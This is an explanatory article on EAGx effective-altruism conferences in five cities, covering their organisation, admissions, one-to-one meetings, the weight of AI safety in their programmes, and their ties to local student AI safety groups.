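# EAGx conferences in Oxford, Cambridge, Boston, Berkeley and New York

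## What EAGx conferences are and when the five cities held them

EAGx conferences are weekend meetings on effective altruism (EA) that local organisers run with money and support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA is a movement of people who try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then act on the answer through their careers or donations. They divide the work into cause areas such as global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Oxford, Cambridge, Boston, Berkeley and New York all have established EA communities with many students in or near them, and for a student drawn to AI safety, an EAGx weekend could be a first chance to meet people who work on it. Most of the evidence on how these weekends went comes from retrospectives by the organisers, who had some reason to judge their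 own events favourably, though several wrote frankly about what went wrong.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also runs an international series of its own, EA Global, and the "x" in EAGx marks the local version, as in TEDx. According to the questions and answers attached to CEA's *EAGxOxford 2026* announcement, CEA staff choose the content, decide on applications and handle the production at EA Global. At an EAGx, the local organisers do all three, while CEA supplies funding, advice and the conference app. EA Global is mostly for people who already understand EA's core ideas and take significant action on them, often as their job. EAGx is for people in the region who know the core ideas and want to learn what to do with them.

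Attendees pay only a small part of what the conferences cost. A standard EA Global ticket is $500, with discounts available, while most EAGx events offer a free ticket. EAGxBoston 2022 charged $50 and admitted students free. The *EAGxBerkeley 2024* page from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) lists tickets at $100, with cheaper options at checkout. CEA covers most of the remaining cost, and its events team wrote in 2023 that most of its own money came from funders concerned with global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

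Each EAGx team exists for only one event. CEA expects four to six paid people to work up to 1,500 hours in total over four to eight months. The New York organisers complained in *EAGxNYC 2023* that this leaves little time to vet colleagues or build a team. The longer *EAGxNYC Retrospective* adds that some of the organisers had never met before they started.

### A typical weekend

Most editions open on Friday afternoon or evening and close on Sunday evening. The Centre for Effective Altruism announced that Cambridge 2023 would start at 2 pm on Friday and end with a reception until about 6 pm on Sunday. Talks and panels run at the same time as workshops on practical matters like planning a career or scoping a project. Attendees can also join meetups for people who share a cause area, profession or background, and "speed friending" sessions, in which strangers briefly introduce themselves to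 one person after another. The Berkeley 2022 team counted 110 sessions in all, the New York team 89 and the Boston team 75.

Speakers also hold office hours, which are small group discussions. In New York, some attendees did not know office hours existed and others expected to queue for a private meeting with the speaker, so the organisers suggested renaming them "Group Q&A". At the career fair, employers and other organisations meet possible recruits. The 2022 Berkeley fair had 31 organisations, Boston's had 22 and New York's had 20. Community members often organise satellite events. Those planned for Cambridge included karaoke, a biosecurity picnic and an AI alignment hackathon.

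The organisers rank the programme below one-to-ones, which are short private meetings between two attendees. In their full retrospective, *EAGxBerkeley 2022*, the Berkeley team call it "a strange reality" that the programme takes so much work when one-to-ones matter most. Attendees arrange these meetings on an app called Swapcard, which opens to them a week or two before the conference. They write profiles saying what they do, what they want to discuss and what help they can offer, then search other profiles and send requests with a time and meeting point. A diligent attendee can have most of the weekend booked before arriving on the Friday.

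The shorter *EAGxBerkeley 2022 Retrospective* says survey respondents reported an average of 9.5 one-to-ones each. Only 34% of attendees responded, and they may well have had more meetings than the rest, so the average for all attendees could be lower. The figure is at least plausible given an outsider's account in Economist Writing Every Day's *Highlights from EAGx Boston*. The writer, a regular at academic conferences, described meeting 13 new people for half an hour each, whereas academics at conferences usually listen to papers and talk to people they already know.

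In Berkeley, some speakers missed their own office hours because they had accepted one-to-ones at the same time. The organizers there also set aside an "Anything but EA" hour on both days, with no meetings on the app and no educational sessions, so that people would play games, meditate or make art instead. Attendees at the 2022 EA Global conferences gave the app, Swapcard, generally negative reviews. CEA explains in *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* that it tried several competitors and looked into building its own app before deciding to stay with Swapcard.

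### The editions

| Edition | Dates | Venue | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley 2016 | 30 April 2016 | Berkeley | about 80 attended |
| Oxford 2022 | 26–27 March 2022 | Examination Schools | over 400 expected |
| Boston 2022 | 1–3 April 2022 | Boston Convention and Exhibition Center | 950 registered |
| Berkeley 2022 | 2–4 December 2022 | Oakland Convention Center | about 550–600 attended |
| Cambridge 2023 | 17–19 March 2023 | Guildhall | 500 planned |
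| New York 2023 | 18–20 August 2023 | Convene, Lower Manhattan | about 510 registered |
| Berkeley 2024 | 7–8 September 2024 | Lighthaven | around 500 planned |
| Berkeley 2026 | 21–23 August 2026 | Lighthaven | around 500 planned |
| Oxford 2026 | 25–27 September 2026 | Examination Schools | no figure announced |

The last column mixes planned numbers, registrations and estimates of attendance, which can differ noticeably. Boston was the largest EAGx up to that time, and dividing the organisers' total cost by their cost per attendee gives 905 people, about 45 fewer than had registered. In New York the headcount changed by more than 5% in the last two days, and one attendee complained about the many nametags left by people who never came. The only figure for Oxford in 2022 is the forecast in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxOxford 2022* announcement. The Cambridge figure of 500 is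 the number the organisers planned for, though they later described the event as on the large side for an EAGx. The Berkeley figures for 2024 and 2026 come from calls for applications published before the events, *Apply now to EAGxBerkeley 2024* and *EAGxBerkeley 2026*.

Berkeley's 2022 conference took place in neighbouring Oakland, at the only Bay Area venue that met the organisers' needs. They found surprisingly few large venues in the area, and this one was free on only one weekend that year. The later Berkeley conferences were held at Lighthaven, an old hotel in Berkeley itself.

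Boston held an EAGx in 2016, earlier than the table shows and at about the same time as Berkeley. The organisers of Boston's 2022 conference advertised it as a return after three years. Cambridge and New York had no EA conferences before 2023.

### Berkeley in 2016

The Berkeley and Boston conferences of 2016 were the first EAGx events. EA Berkeley, a student club, organised the one-day Berkeley conference. Shah and Cotra, who wrote the club's retrospective that August, thought the day went decently but had less impact than the club's other work. Later organising teams rated their own conferences much more favourably.

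The club had eleven weeks to prepare. It spent $2,721, recovered $816 from tickets and paid the difference itself. EA Outreach, the organisation then responsible for EAGx, had told the club in February that it could apply for a grant, but then missed three of its own deadlines for producing the application form. An EA Outreach staff member replied to the retrospective that the organisation had been wrong to run both conferences at once when they were the first of their kind, and to leave them to one colleague who was still a student. EA Outreach became part of CEA the same year.

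The organisers had wanted students who were new to EA. Of the 89 people who said how well they knew the movement, 28 had never heard of it or did not really know what it was, 46 knew its main organisations, and 15 said they knew as much as the organisers or more. (An estimated 80 people attended, so either that estimate is low or some who answered did not come.) Shah and Cotra concluded that over a third of those present, and probably half, fell outside the intended audience. Where there is a large EA community, its members will come to any nearby conference.

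Shah and Cotra then tried to estimate the value of the day in Giving What We Can pledges, which are promises to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Two attendees had taken the pledge by late August, but Shah and Cotra guessed that the conference had little to do with it. In a follow-up survey, 7% of respondents said a talk or panel had changed their career plans. The pair gave this little weight because, in their experience, few such changes actually happen. Overall, they would rather have had four to six additional pledges than the conference.

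Organising the conference took the club about 280 hours, and its other work that spring took about 550. The organisers judged that the other work had about five times the impact, or two to three times as much per hour. The per-hour ratio rises to nearly five if the conference's total also includes some 220 hours of speakers' time.

The weak point is the factor of five, which depends on how one values chance meetings. Shah and Cotra count networking among the effects and mention that EA Berkeley began with two students who met at EA Global. Even so, they would have traded all the harder-to-measure effects for one or two pledges. If a conference's value lies mostly in a few such meetings, an estimate made four months later will probably miss it. The team lead at Cambridge made roughly this argument in 2023, suggesting that a small number of deep collaborations might account for most of the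 value. But claims about rare and distant benefits are hard to check, and the Berkeley students did at least compare their conference with another use of their time.

Their doubts apply most directly to a one-day event meant to interest newcomers. The later conferences have a different main purpose. CEA now tells EAGx organisers that it supports the events primarily to connect the community, and also to introduce ideas. The emphasis on connection is why the conferences offer a long weekend of one-to-ones.

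### What came next in each city

Boston and New York later hosted EA Global. In 2022, CEA held its East Coast EA Global in Washington, and the conferences there, in London and in San Francisco each had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people. For 2023 it chose Boston instead, on 27–29 October, and gave no reason in its published plan. Asked why Boston was also the favourite for 2024, a member of the events team said that some people working in Washington feared an EA Global would draw unwanted attention to their work, partly because EA had a poor reputation in some policy circles. The team member did not say whether the same concern had influenced the 2023 choice. CEA did open applications for a second Boston conference (*Upcoming EA conferences in 2024*).

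New York's case is better documented. A commenter on CEA's plan for 2023 hoped that a successful EAGx would lead to an EA Global in the city. In *Announcing EA Global*, Burduk and Harling (2025) named New York as the host for 10–12 October 2025, partly because of the 2023 conference. They also wanted to try rotating the event between East Coast cities, considered New York one of the largest EA hubs in the world, and hoped for closer ties with its finance, media and philanthropy sectors. CEA's *Upcoming conferences* calendar lists EA Global in New York again on 16–18 October 2026.

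Two conferences in one region can interfere with each other. New York's EAGx came only two months before EA Global in Boston, and its organisers later advised others to keep the two kinds of event as far apart as possible. One small benefit was that the organisers, who found it cheaper to buy some furniture than to rent it, arranged in advance for the Boston conference to reuse it.

Berkeley and Oxford both returned to EAGx. Berkeley's return may be connected to CEA's decision to devote its February 2024 Bay Area EA Global to global catastrophic risks. In the discussion of that decision, a member of the events team said they were considering a Bay Area EAGx for all cause areas, if they could find organisers and funding. Berkeley's EAGx followed that September, with sessions on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. CEA gives no reason for choosing either city in its 2026 announcements.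 Cambridge is not on the 2026 calendar.

The only sources for the two 2026 conferences are announcements. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxBerkeley 2026* page lists planned talks, workshops, office hours, meetups and one-to-ones from Friday evening to Sunday evening, and the Oxford page lists much the same, starting on Friday afternoon. Both teams were still asking for speaker and topic suggestions when the pages were published, so the programmes were not yet final.

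## Deciding whom to admit and matching newcomers with advisers

An EAGx team has to decide early whom the conference is for, because the value of a weekend of one-to-ones depends on who is there to meet. Boston's organisers expected mostly American college students in 2022. The United States had not had an EA conference since 2019, and they estimated that about 1,500 students had finished an EA course since then. They hoped for 1,000 attendees, 60–75% of them newcomers who knew the basic ideas but had little experience of the community or its work. The rest would be experienced members, mentors and subject experts.

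Oxford's conference, a week earlier, was for students and young professionals. For Berkeley that December, Elika Somani, one of the three organisers, invited students and people early in their careers who had spent roughly 20–50 hours engaging with EA, and in the same announcement asked for people willing to mentor them. Cambridge put the existing community first. Its team aimed to connect EA people in the UK, then to welcome the less well-connected among them, and then to inspire action, according to the list under the EAGxCambridge retrospective.

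The New York organisers came closest to holding a conference specifically for students. The city has a huge student population but few universities or schools with an active EA group, and they thought one event could introduce many students to the ideas and link their groups. They also considered a conference for philanthropists and activists outside EA, and another on a narrower set of cause areas. According to *EAGxNYC 2023*, they dropped all three ideas because they had too little time to risk an untried format. They chose people who had already been active in EA, so a student who had only read about AI safety probably had a better chance of being admitted in Boston.

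By 2026 the invitations were broader. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that year's Oxford conference is for the whole UK and Irish community, including people with years of experience and specialists with little involvement in EA. The Berkeley conference covers the Bay Area and the West Coast, and the Centre asks for experienced practitioners in fields such as AI and biosecurity who want to support others.

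One reason may be that beginners now have their own events. *EAGx and Summit events are coming up* (2026) describes EAGx as a conference for people already engaged with EA or doing related professional work, and recommends EA Summits, which have more introductory content, to curious newcomers. The division is not very strict, since *EA Global 2026*, the call for applications to CEA's own conferences, still directs people newer to EA towards EAGx. Across 2024 and 2025, EAGx teams accepted about 82% of undergraduate applicants, and about 76% of undergraduates applying for the first time.

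The 2026 conferences exclude anyone under 18. CEA used to admit minors with a chaperone but says its insurance no longer allows this. Cambridge had already set a minimum age of 18 in 2023, whereas the 2022 Berkeley team had to consider minors sharing hotel rooms with strangers. The rule would also have excluded part of the potential audience for New York's student conference, which might have drawn students from the city's high schools.

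### From application to registration

Applicants fill in a short form about their interests and their engagement with EA. The organisers review it, and anyone they accept must then register separately. (Some New Yorkers took their reminders to register for reminders to apply, and ignored them because they had already applied.)

| Edition | Applied | Accepted | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston 2022 | 1,283 | 1,005 | 950 |
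| Berkeley 2022 | 900 | – | 600 |
| New York 2023 | about 655 | about 540, plus 75 invited directly | about 510 |

Boston accepted 78% of its applicants and New York about 82%. The Berkeley team reports an acceptance rate of 67%, but this is registrations divided by applications, so the real rate was higher if anyone accepted did not register. About 5% of those offered a place in Boston and about 17% in New York did not take it up.

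Boston's reviewers, who included volunteers and CEA staff, first trained on sample applications so that they would apply the same standard. Berkeley's reviewers did too, though Mat Allen, another organiser, thought the samples were too obvious to prepare them much for real applications. Most applications there took only a few minutes to review. The reviewers often found written recommendations from local group organisers useful, which presumably helped students from universities with an established group.

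The Boston organizers also gave priority to applicants from the Americas and encouraged Europeans to go to Oxford instead. They made exceptions for people with particular expertise and for those about to move to the United States. About 30 people attended both conferences.

The New York team favoured locals, partly to save on travel grants and partly because EA Global in Boston would soon serve an international audience. This partly backfired, because the team put many otherwise qualified outsiders on a waiting list to keep places for New Yorkers, who then applied late. Locals made up about a third of those admitted and between a third and a half of those who came.

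### Late applications

About 24% of New York's applications (some 157) arrived in the last four days before the deadline. The organisers didn't know how many good applicants were still to come, and so how high to set the bar, so they put some early applicants on the waiting list. By the time they could offer them places, some could no longer arrange the travel or the time off. The shorter *EAGxNYC 2023* retrospective points out that this penalises conscientious applicants. The team has no count of the people it lost this way, but it observed that many who applied early and had to wait did not attend.

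In Boston about 100 applications came in after the deadline, mostly from people who were not new to EA. Handling them took up to one person's full-time work in the final week. The team complained that regular attendees had learned to expect an exception, especially if they knew an organiser.

The rush in Berkeley hurt newcomers most. On the final day, the team had about 100 places left for 150–200 applicants. Admission gets stricter as places run out, and first-time applicants, many of whom apply near the deadline, are the most likely to be rejected. Then 70–100 registrants did not attend, about as many people as the team had just turned away.

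Somani drew on this experience in *Proposed improvements to EAG(x) admissions process*, which recommends that organisers refuse late applications or at least treat them consistently. It also suggests asking regular attendees whether they would give up their place to a first-timer, and charging everyone who can afford it so that they feel more committed to coming. Ollie Base of CEA's events team replied that Berkeley had been unusual because a new application form had delayed its opening and a cut to the catering budget had put a hard limit on numbers. Base agreed about firmer deadlines but was hesitant about charging because it might deter people, particularly students.

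Berkeley's applications do seem to have come unusually late, with 22% arriving in the last three days, compared with 12% in Boston and 9% in Singapore. The conference took place only weeks after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, and Base thought this was a plausible cause. But New York had a similar rush nine months later, so the collapse cannot be the whole explanation.

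Cambridge announced that it would reject every late application. Deadlines have not moved much earlier, although Base had hoped they would. New York's was 18 days before the conference, Berkeley's was six days before in 2024 and 14 in 2026, and Oxford's was 12 days before in both 2022 and 2026. A commenter on the New York retrospective proposed charging late applicants perhaps $50 for each day they are late. This would compensate the organisers for the trouble, and they might enforce it, whereas few of them are willing to refuse a valuable latecomer.

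### How many advisers a conference needs

Admitting more newcomers increases the demand for advice and reduces the number of people who can give it. Suppose 70% of Boston's 950 registered attendees were newcomers. That would make 665 newcomers and 285 experienced people. If each newcomer wanted three meetings with someone experienced, the experienced people would have to give 1,995 meetings, or seven each.

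The number of meetings each experienced person must give rises quickly with the share of newcomers. If that share is p and each newcomer gets three meetings, the number is 3p/(1 − p), which is 4.5 at the lower end of Boston's target range (60%) and nine at the upper end (75%). An adviser with seven newcomers to see and time for 9.5 one-to-ones, the average at Berkeley, could hold two or three other meetings.

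The example also treats advisers as interchangeable, which they are not. If half the newcomers want to discuss AI safety but only a quarter of the experienced people work on it, each of those advisers would have to give 14 meetings. Newcomers also advise one another, and some would rather go to talks, so demand may well be lower than three meetings per newcomer.

Complaints from attendees suggest that Berkeley did have the shortage. Those who had been to other EA conferences found "more students and fewer professionals", and one said that some meetups had too few professionals for the many students trying to network. *EAGxBerkeley 2022* reports that one attendee spent a lot of time on requests from very junior students and often could not answer their questions.

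Yet Tzu Kit Chan, the third organiser, wished that more students had come. The conference clashed with university exams, and someone who had encouraged undergraduates to apply reported that a third of them skipped it because of schoolwork. If attendees still thought there were too many students, the conference probably had too few experienced people. The organisers had not expected this in the Bay Area, which has a large EA community, and Somani had written to many local members asking them to come. She later complained that people already deeply involved in EA were especially likely to register and then not come.

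### Stewardship

New York's organisers tried to match people themselves, a practice they call stewardship. While reading applications, they noted who seemed likely to make a good mentor or mentee in a particular field, then sent each person a list of suggested contacts. The judgments were subjective, and the team had to make many of them before it knew who else would be coming. Much of the work also came at the end of admissions, when the late applications arrived.

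One mentor received a list of fifteen suggested mentees and invited them all to a joint session early in the conference. Most of them came, and it lasted an hour, whereas separate half-hour meetings with all fifteen would have taken seven and a half. The mentor thought the session was a much better use of time, partly because everyone knew they were there as mentor or mentees. It also led to more productive one-to-ones with some of them afterwards.

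The organisers suggested offering this option to all mentors in future. In the illustration above, seven newcomers could share one or two hours of an adviser's time, though a group session cannot cover any one person's plans in depth. Based on feedback, the team considered its matchmaking, which included meetups, one of the best uses of its time. It did not publish how many pairs met or what came of the meetings.

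### What attendees made of the one-to-ones

Most attendees had to find their own advisers, and two people at their first EA conference, in Oxford in 2022, had very different weekends. One, who ran a small research project on mental health, filtered the profiles on Swapcard, the conference app, by field and read 30–50 of them. A day or two after the app opened, this attendee wrote to about 15 people, explaining what each side might gain from meeting. All of them accepted, and the attendee had 20 one-to-ones over the weekend.

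More than half of these consisted mainly of giving advice, although the attendee had been in the job for only five months. A few months of full-time work and a grant counted as experience among so many students. This makes it a little easier to find enough advisers, since people who would not think of themselves as advisers can also fill the role. A Boston attendee with no full-time project replied that last-minute requests had worked nearly as well.

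The other was Olivia, who described the weekend in *What I learnt from attending EAGx Oxford*. She worked in communications for a housing association, had discovered EA about seven months before, and came alone. She learned only the day before that the main point was one-to-ones, and by then she had filled her schedule with talks and workshops. She found her few meetings really valuable and wished for more. She also wanted a meetup for people who were "lonely and new", since there were several for other groups, such as religious attendees.

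Base, who had helped to organise the conference, promised better guidance in future. Another first-timer recommended volunteering as a way to make about ten instant friends. For 2026 the Oxford organisers scheduled three information sessions before applications closed. Their call for applications says that attendees have a dozen one-to-ones on average and that most people get most of the conference's value from them.

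Younger attendees sometimes advised older ones. In *Highlights from EAGx Boston*, an economist recalls meeting several senior researchers from charities but getting the most lasting ideas from undergraduates. One of these was to publish a list of research ideas that the economist would never have time to pursue.

### Age, gender and elitism

The average survey respondent in Berkeley was 25.6 years old. "It's too young," one wrote. "Let's get retired people in here." The team advised future organisers to contact professional groups outside EA, which it considered an underrated way to find attendees.

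Boston's organisers were worried that only 27% of their survey respondents were female, compared with about 45% on the application forms. They wondered whether men were more likely to complete the survey. This is quite possible, because 935 people answered the first question but only about 50 answered some of the later ones. The application figure is probably the better guide to who attended.

In New York the imbalance appeared among the applicants, and early on fewer than 30% gave pronouns other than "he/him". The organisers focused on reaching a wider range of people and debated whether to favour applicants from under-represented groups. Women in the discussion objected that a lower bar could leave female attendees feeling they had not earned their place. The team gave some preference anyway. Reviewers could see who the applicants were and judged them largely by impression, so the preference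 might only offset the reviewers' own bias. The organisers said they could not tell whether it had gone further than that. Of those accepted, 51% gave male pronouns, 31% female and 4% others, while 15% gave none. Survey respondents still described the attendees as mostly young, male or working in tech.

Respondents in Berkeley complained of elitism and of feeling that others condescended to them or did not take them seriously. They gave the conference 4.4 out of 5 for making them feel welcome but only 3.8 for the humility with which people expressed their beliefs. One had met people who thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what humans can, was so close that community health and diversity no longer mattered. Meeting such people first could put off a student hoping to enter AI safety.

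The Berkeley organisers listed these remarks without disputing them. Somani wrote that nobody talks about how hard it is to be a gatekeeper and reject people who want to become more involved. Chan found it especially tough when a newcomer's chance of coming depended on travel funding. New York's team, by contrast, regretted not checking applicants more carefully, which might have prevented a few incidents at its conference, most of them involving one person.

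## Building the programme: AI safety and the university groups

An EAGx team should choose speakers partly to suit the people it admits, but the speakers it announces also influence who applies. In Berkeley the organisers decided to emphasise AI safety. In New York they looked for AI speakers late, because attendees wanted them. In Cambridge the programme ended up with more of a focus on AI than the organisers had intended.

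### Berkeley and New York

The Bay Area has many AI safety organisations. According to *EAGxBerkeley 2022*, this gave the organisers applicants interested in AI safety and potential speakers nearby, so "a pretty strong AI safety focus" made sense. They also included rationality, the study of how to think and decide well, because many people in the area are interested in it. Attendees enjoyed the rationality workshops so much that the team recommended them to future organisers.

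The team's method favoured the fields best represented locally. It wrote a long list of possible speakers, with local people first, settled on themes, and then approached a few people in each cause area until it had enough. It ended up with 40–50 speakers, which it thought was more than average. Of these, 10–20 were local people who held office hours or joined panels. A nearby AI researcher could easily join a panel for an hour, whereas a global health expert might have to travel across the country.

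Somani tried not to schedule two speakers from the same cause area at once, so someone interested in AI safety could in principle attend most of the AI sessions. The retrospective doesn't break down the 110 sessions by cause, so it is hard to judge how strongly the programme focused on AI safety.

According to the *EAGxNYC Retrospective*, attendees in New York were far more interested in AI safety and governance than in other causes, and the team did not have enough speakers and had to search at short notice for experienced AI professionals. The organisers suspected that they had partly caused this imbalance by not announcing speakers in advance, since publicising some of the talks on other causes earlier might have attracted more applicants interested in those causes.

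That may well be true, but it explains only why other causes attracted few people. No speakers had been announced, so applicants presumably reported the interests they already had, and for many of them that was AI. When one possible venue clashed with a summit on animal advocacy, the team considered making the conference purely longtermist (about protecting the far future), which would probably have given AI even more room.

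### How Cambridge missed its balance

The Cambridge organisers' written plan gave the highest priority to AI risk, global health and poverty, and biosecurity. Animals and research on how to compare causes came second, and the team hoped to include nuclear war, climate change, conflict between great powers, and better reasoning and decision-making in institutions. The EAGxCambridge announcement reflected this range, and only one of the six featured sessions or speakers it listed was about AI.

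The finished programme was less evenly divided between subjects. In the comments on the EAGxCambridge retrospective, the team lead listed the number of talks and workshops (excluding meetups) on each subject, the number of people invited, and the percentage who were interested.

| Subject | Invited | Interested | Talks and workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA itself | 26 | 65% | 15 |
| AI | 23 | 39% | 9 |
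| Biosecurity | 15 | 33% | 4 |
| Global health and development | 14 | 43% | 4 |
| Animals | 13 | 46% | 4 |
| Other existential risks | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Other | 4 | 25% | – |

(The invitation figures for other existential risks come from subtracting biosecurity from the team's total for all catastrophic risks except AI.)

Nine of the 42 sessions (21%) were about AI, and 15 (36%) were about EA itself. Of the 27 sessions not about EA itself, a third were about AI, ten were about biosecurity or other existential risks, and only eight were about global health or animals. The programme therefore leaned towards catastrophic risks in general as well as towards AI.

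The team lead explained from memory why so many invitations went to AI speakers. One member of the content team worked in AI safety, and halfway through the preparations the team lead asked them to specialise in AI sessions. The team lead handled every other subject while also running the conference, so the list of possible AI speakers grew faster than the others. Shortly before the conference, the team found that it had too little content and sent out many invitations from these lists. The team lead described this as a choice, made under severe constraints, to give up some diversity of causes in order to fill the programme.

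AI's large share came from the number of invitations, since only 39% of those invited to speak on AI were interested, compared with about 49% of all invitees. If the team had invited 23 people from global health instead of 14, and the same proportion had been interested, it would have had about ten interested speakers instead of six. One answer more or less would change the global health rate by seven percentage points, so the small differences in rates between AI, animals and global health mean little.

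The team lead also wrote that organisers have limited control over balance because it depends on who replies. This fits biosecurity, where the organisers sent 15 invitations and found only five interested people, and sessions on EA itself, which were the easiest to book. For AI and global health, the organisers had more control than the team lead implied, since they decided how many people to ask. The team lead advised future teams to start early and keep track of the balance throughout.

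### Complaints about too much AI

A reader who works on global health found the small amount of content on the subject "a bit heartbreaking". The reader guessed that more than a sixteenth of attendees would be interested in it, and supposed that EA as a whole was moving away from it. (Global health's share of the sessions was in fact nearer a tenth, though still less than half of AI's.)

The team lead agreed that the conference had not offered enough variety, which had seemed vital because EA should be a research question and not "a pile of 'knowledge'" for newcomers to absorb. The team lead also thought that an EAGx should do more than an EA Global to show the range of causes, because its audience is less experienced. The reader was encouraged to learn that the imbalance was unintentional.

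Some survey respondents in Berkeley thought the conference was too focused on AI safety. Attendees also wanted an easier way to tell who was interested in AI safety and who mainly cared about other causes, which would help people choose one-to-ones from hundreds of profiles. Another respondent wanted the events to show more of the disagreements within the community. The organisers included these comments in their retrospective without replying to them, although they had explained earlier that the applicants and speakers available to them were interested in AI.

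That is a good reason if applicants have already chosen AI safety, but a weaker one if they are still comparing causes, because they may take the programme as a sign of which cause the community considers most important. Attendees at Berkeley could still learn about other causes. One respondent's most valuable experience was learning about the Good Food Institute's efforts to move people away from eating meat. If one-to-ones matter more than talks, as the organisers believed, a more varied set of attendees would help someone interested in global health more than a few extra talks would.

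In its announcements for 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that Berkeley would focus on "a diverse range of cause areas". It said Oxford would cover AI safety, which it listed first, as well as biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, and would include sessions on how to choose between causes.

### What a newcomer to AI safety could do

A student new to the subject could have started in Cambridge with Esben Kran's talk, "Testing Your Suitability For AI Alignment Research". Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Nora Ammann spoke about directions for research on alignment in natural and artificial intelligence, and Ben Cottier spoke about the rising cost of training AI and its implications. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, gave a fireside chat (an informal interview on stage). The organisers had advertised him as speaking on how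 to align AI systems safely.

Of these, Kran's talk seems closest to the organisers' aim of inspiring people to act. They had encouraged speakers to include practical next steps and tried to prioritise workshops people could act on, such as one on founding a charity. Participants in the planned AI alignment hackathon would work together on a short project.

CEA put all four talks online, along with 15 others from the conference, so students can watch them without attending. Students who only watch the recordings miss the chance to discuss their own plans with someone at the conference. When the Berkeley team asked attendees for their most valuable experience, common answers included talking to researchers and other experts in AI safety and governance, and getting advice on careers and research. Others had found research collaborators and mentors. The retrospective does not include the number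 of people who gave each answer. There were too few experienced attendees for everyone who wanted such advice to get it.

### Cambridge's AI safety group

Many universities also have AI safety groups, which run courses, research projects and events during term. These groups could send members to an EAGx or recruit new ones there.

Cambridge has the clearest connection between an EA group and student research on AI safety. Good Ventures, a foundation, records a grant of £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism, recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The grant supported Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme intended to pair students researching AI safety with experienced supervisors.

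The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) also shared premises with the EA group. CAISH members could use the Meridian, an office on Sidney Street, and EA Cambridge's *What We Do* lists the same office as the venue for most of its events. A shared office makes it easy to meet but does not show that the two groups planned anything together.

There is less evidence connecting the hub with the conference. CAISH was only six months old in March 2023 and had one full-time organiser, Hannah Erlebach. Erlebach's advertisement for a successor that summer, *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time* (2023), listed the hub's reading groups, supervised research projects and two machine learning bootcamps, but did not mention EAGx. Erlebach also named Krueger's lab as one of the city's strengths, but the overlap is weak evidence of cooperation, since the organisers of any local event on AI safety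 would have wanted Krueger as a speaker. The announcement does not identify the hackathon's host. The only recorded talk credited to a local group came from the Cambridge Alternative Protein Project.

One of the hub's bootcamps began a week after the conference, but anyone who first heard about it at the conference was too late to join. Applications for the bootcamp had closed on 26 February, according to *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (2023), and the hub aimed to send out its decisions by 3 March, the day applications for the conference closed.

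At the two-week bootcamp, 20–25 participants would build neural networks, including a small language model, and practise working out what happens inside them. The hub provided free accommodation and expected strong competition, as 125 people had applied for 20 places in the previous round. Participants also met people who could advise them. Richard Ren, an undergraduate who attended in January, recalled discussing careers with an economics PhD and with someone from an AI research group "in the Cambridge EA office". EAGx organisers hope to provide much the same benefit through one-to-ones.

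In 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) advertised for a manager to run fellowships, workshops and a research programme called MARS, and to help people move from being interested in AI safety to working on it. Its student society description also lists a six-week "Fast-Track" course and paper discussions with guest researchers. Neither the advert nor the description mentions EA, although the hub posted the job on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy has also funded the hub directly, with a grant of £164,884 described in *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs*.

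### Oxford

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), previously a team called OxAI Safety and Governance, became independent in summer 2024, more than two years after the city's 2022 conference. OAISI's *About Us* describes it as an organisation that supports AI safety research and introduces Oxford students to the field, and does not mention EA. It recommends introductory courses to beginners, and research programmes such as Cambridge's MARS to people who know the basics. It does not recommend EAGx.

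Some of OAISI's people did come through EA. James Lester, its president, became concerned about extreme risks from AI through the EA community in 2022, while studying economics at Cambridge. He does not mention a conference in his profile, and Cambridge's EAGx had not yet taken place. He also invites people there to get in touch, "especially if you're from an EA, policy or less technical background", so OAISI expects members from several backgrounds, including EA.

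OAISI now recruits mainly through its mailing list, reading groups and courses. Its introductory fellowship in early 2025 took two hours a week for six weeks, in groups of five to eight. Everyone studied the fundamentals for the first half and then specialised in technical work or governance. OAISI also used the EA Forum to advertise its fourth research bootcamp, a full-time course from 28 June to 10 July 2026.

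OAISI's known conference work in 2026 was supplying volunteers for the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), a free, one-day specialist event on 14 May. TAIS had room for 300 people at the Examination Schools, where EAGxOxford was due to meet in September. A student who had already decided on AI safety could attend TAIS without first learning about EA, while someone still deciding between AI and biosecurity would have had more reason to wait for EAGx.

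### Boston, Berkeley and New York

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in spring 2022, the same season as EAGxBoston, and by the following year it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship, as The Harvard Crimson reported. The timing is the only evidence that the conference played a part in the team's founding. Boston's organisers named themselves and more than 40 volunteers in their retrospective but did not mention an AI safety group. Nathan and Darnell (2023) highlighted two Boston talks in *2022 EA conference talks are now live*, one about a vaccine company and the other about building university groups for EA.

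Some of Boston's organisers and volunteers went on to help run later EAGx conferences. Mat Allen and Tzu Kit Chan volunteered in Boston before helping to run Berkeley. Four of the five people who were at some point on New York's core team had organised or volunteered in Boston.

The student groups in Boston chose to recruit differently. The organisers of the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment credited their success partly to outreach that stressed the technically interesting side of alignment "rather than its altruistic importance", and partly to networks of friends. In one semester they had 130 people in 13 weekly reading groups and took 85 on two retreats. EAGx organisers look for applicants who already know EA's ideas, so a student who joined out of interest in the technical problems might not have thought of applying.

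In Berkeley and New York, the conference organisers worked mainly through EA groups. The Berkeley team contacted every EA group in its target area, asked group leaders to encourage suitable members to apply, and sent student groups several reminders. New York's local partner was EA NYC, the city's EA group. Neither team's retrospective mentions an AI safety group at Berkeley, Columbia or New York University, but the retrospectives don't list the organisations at the career fairs, so such a group could have had a table at one.

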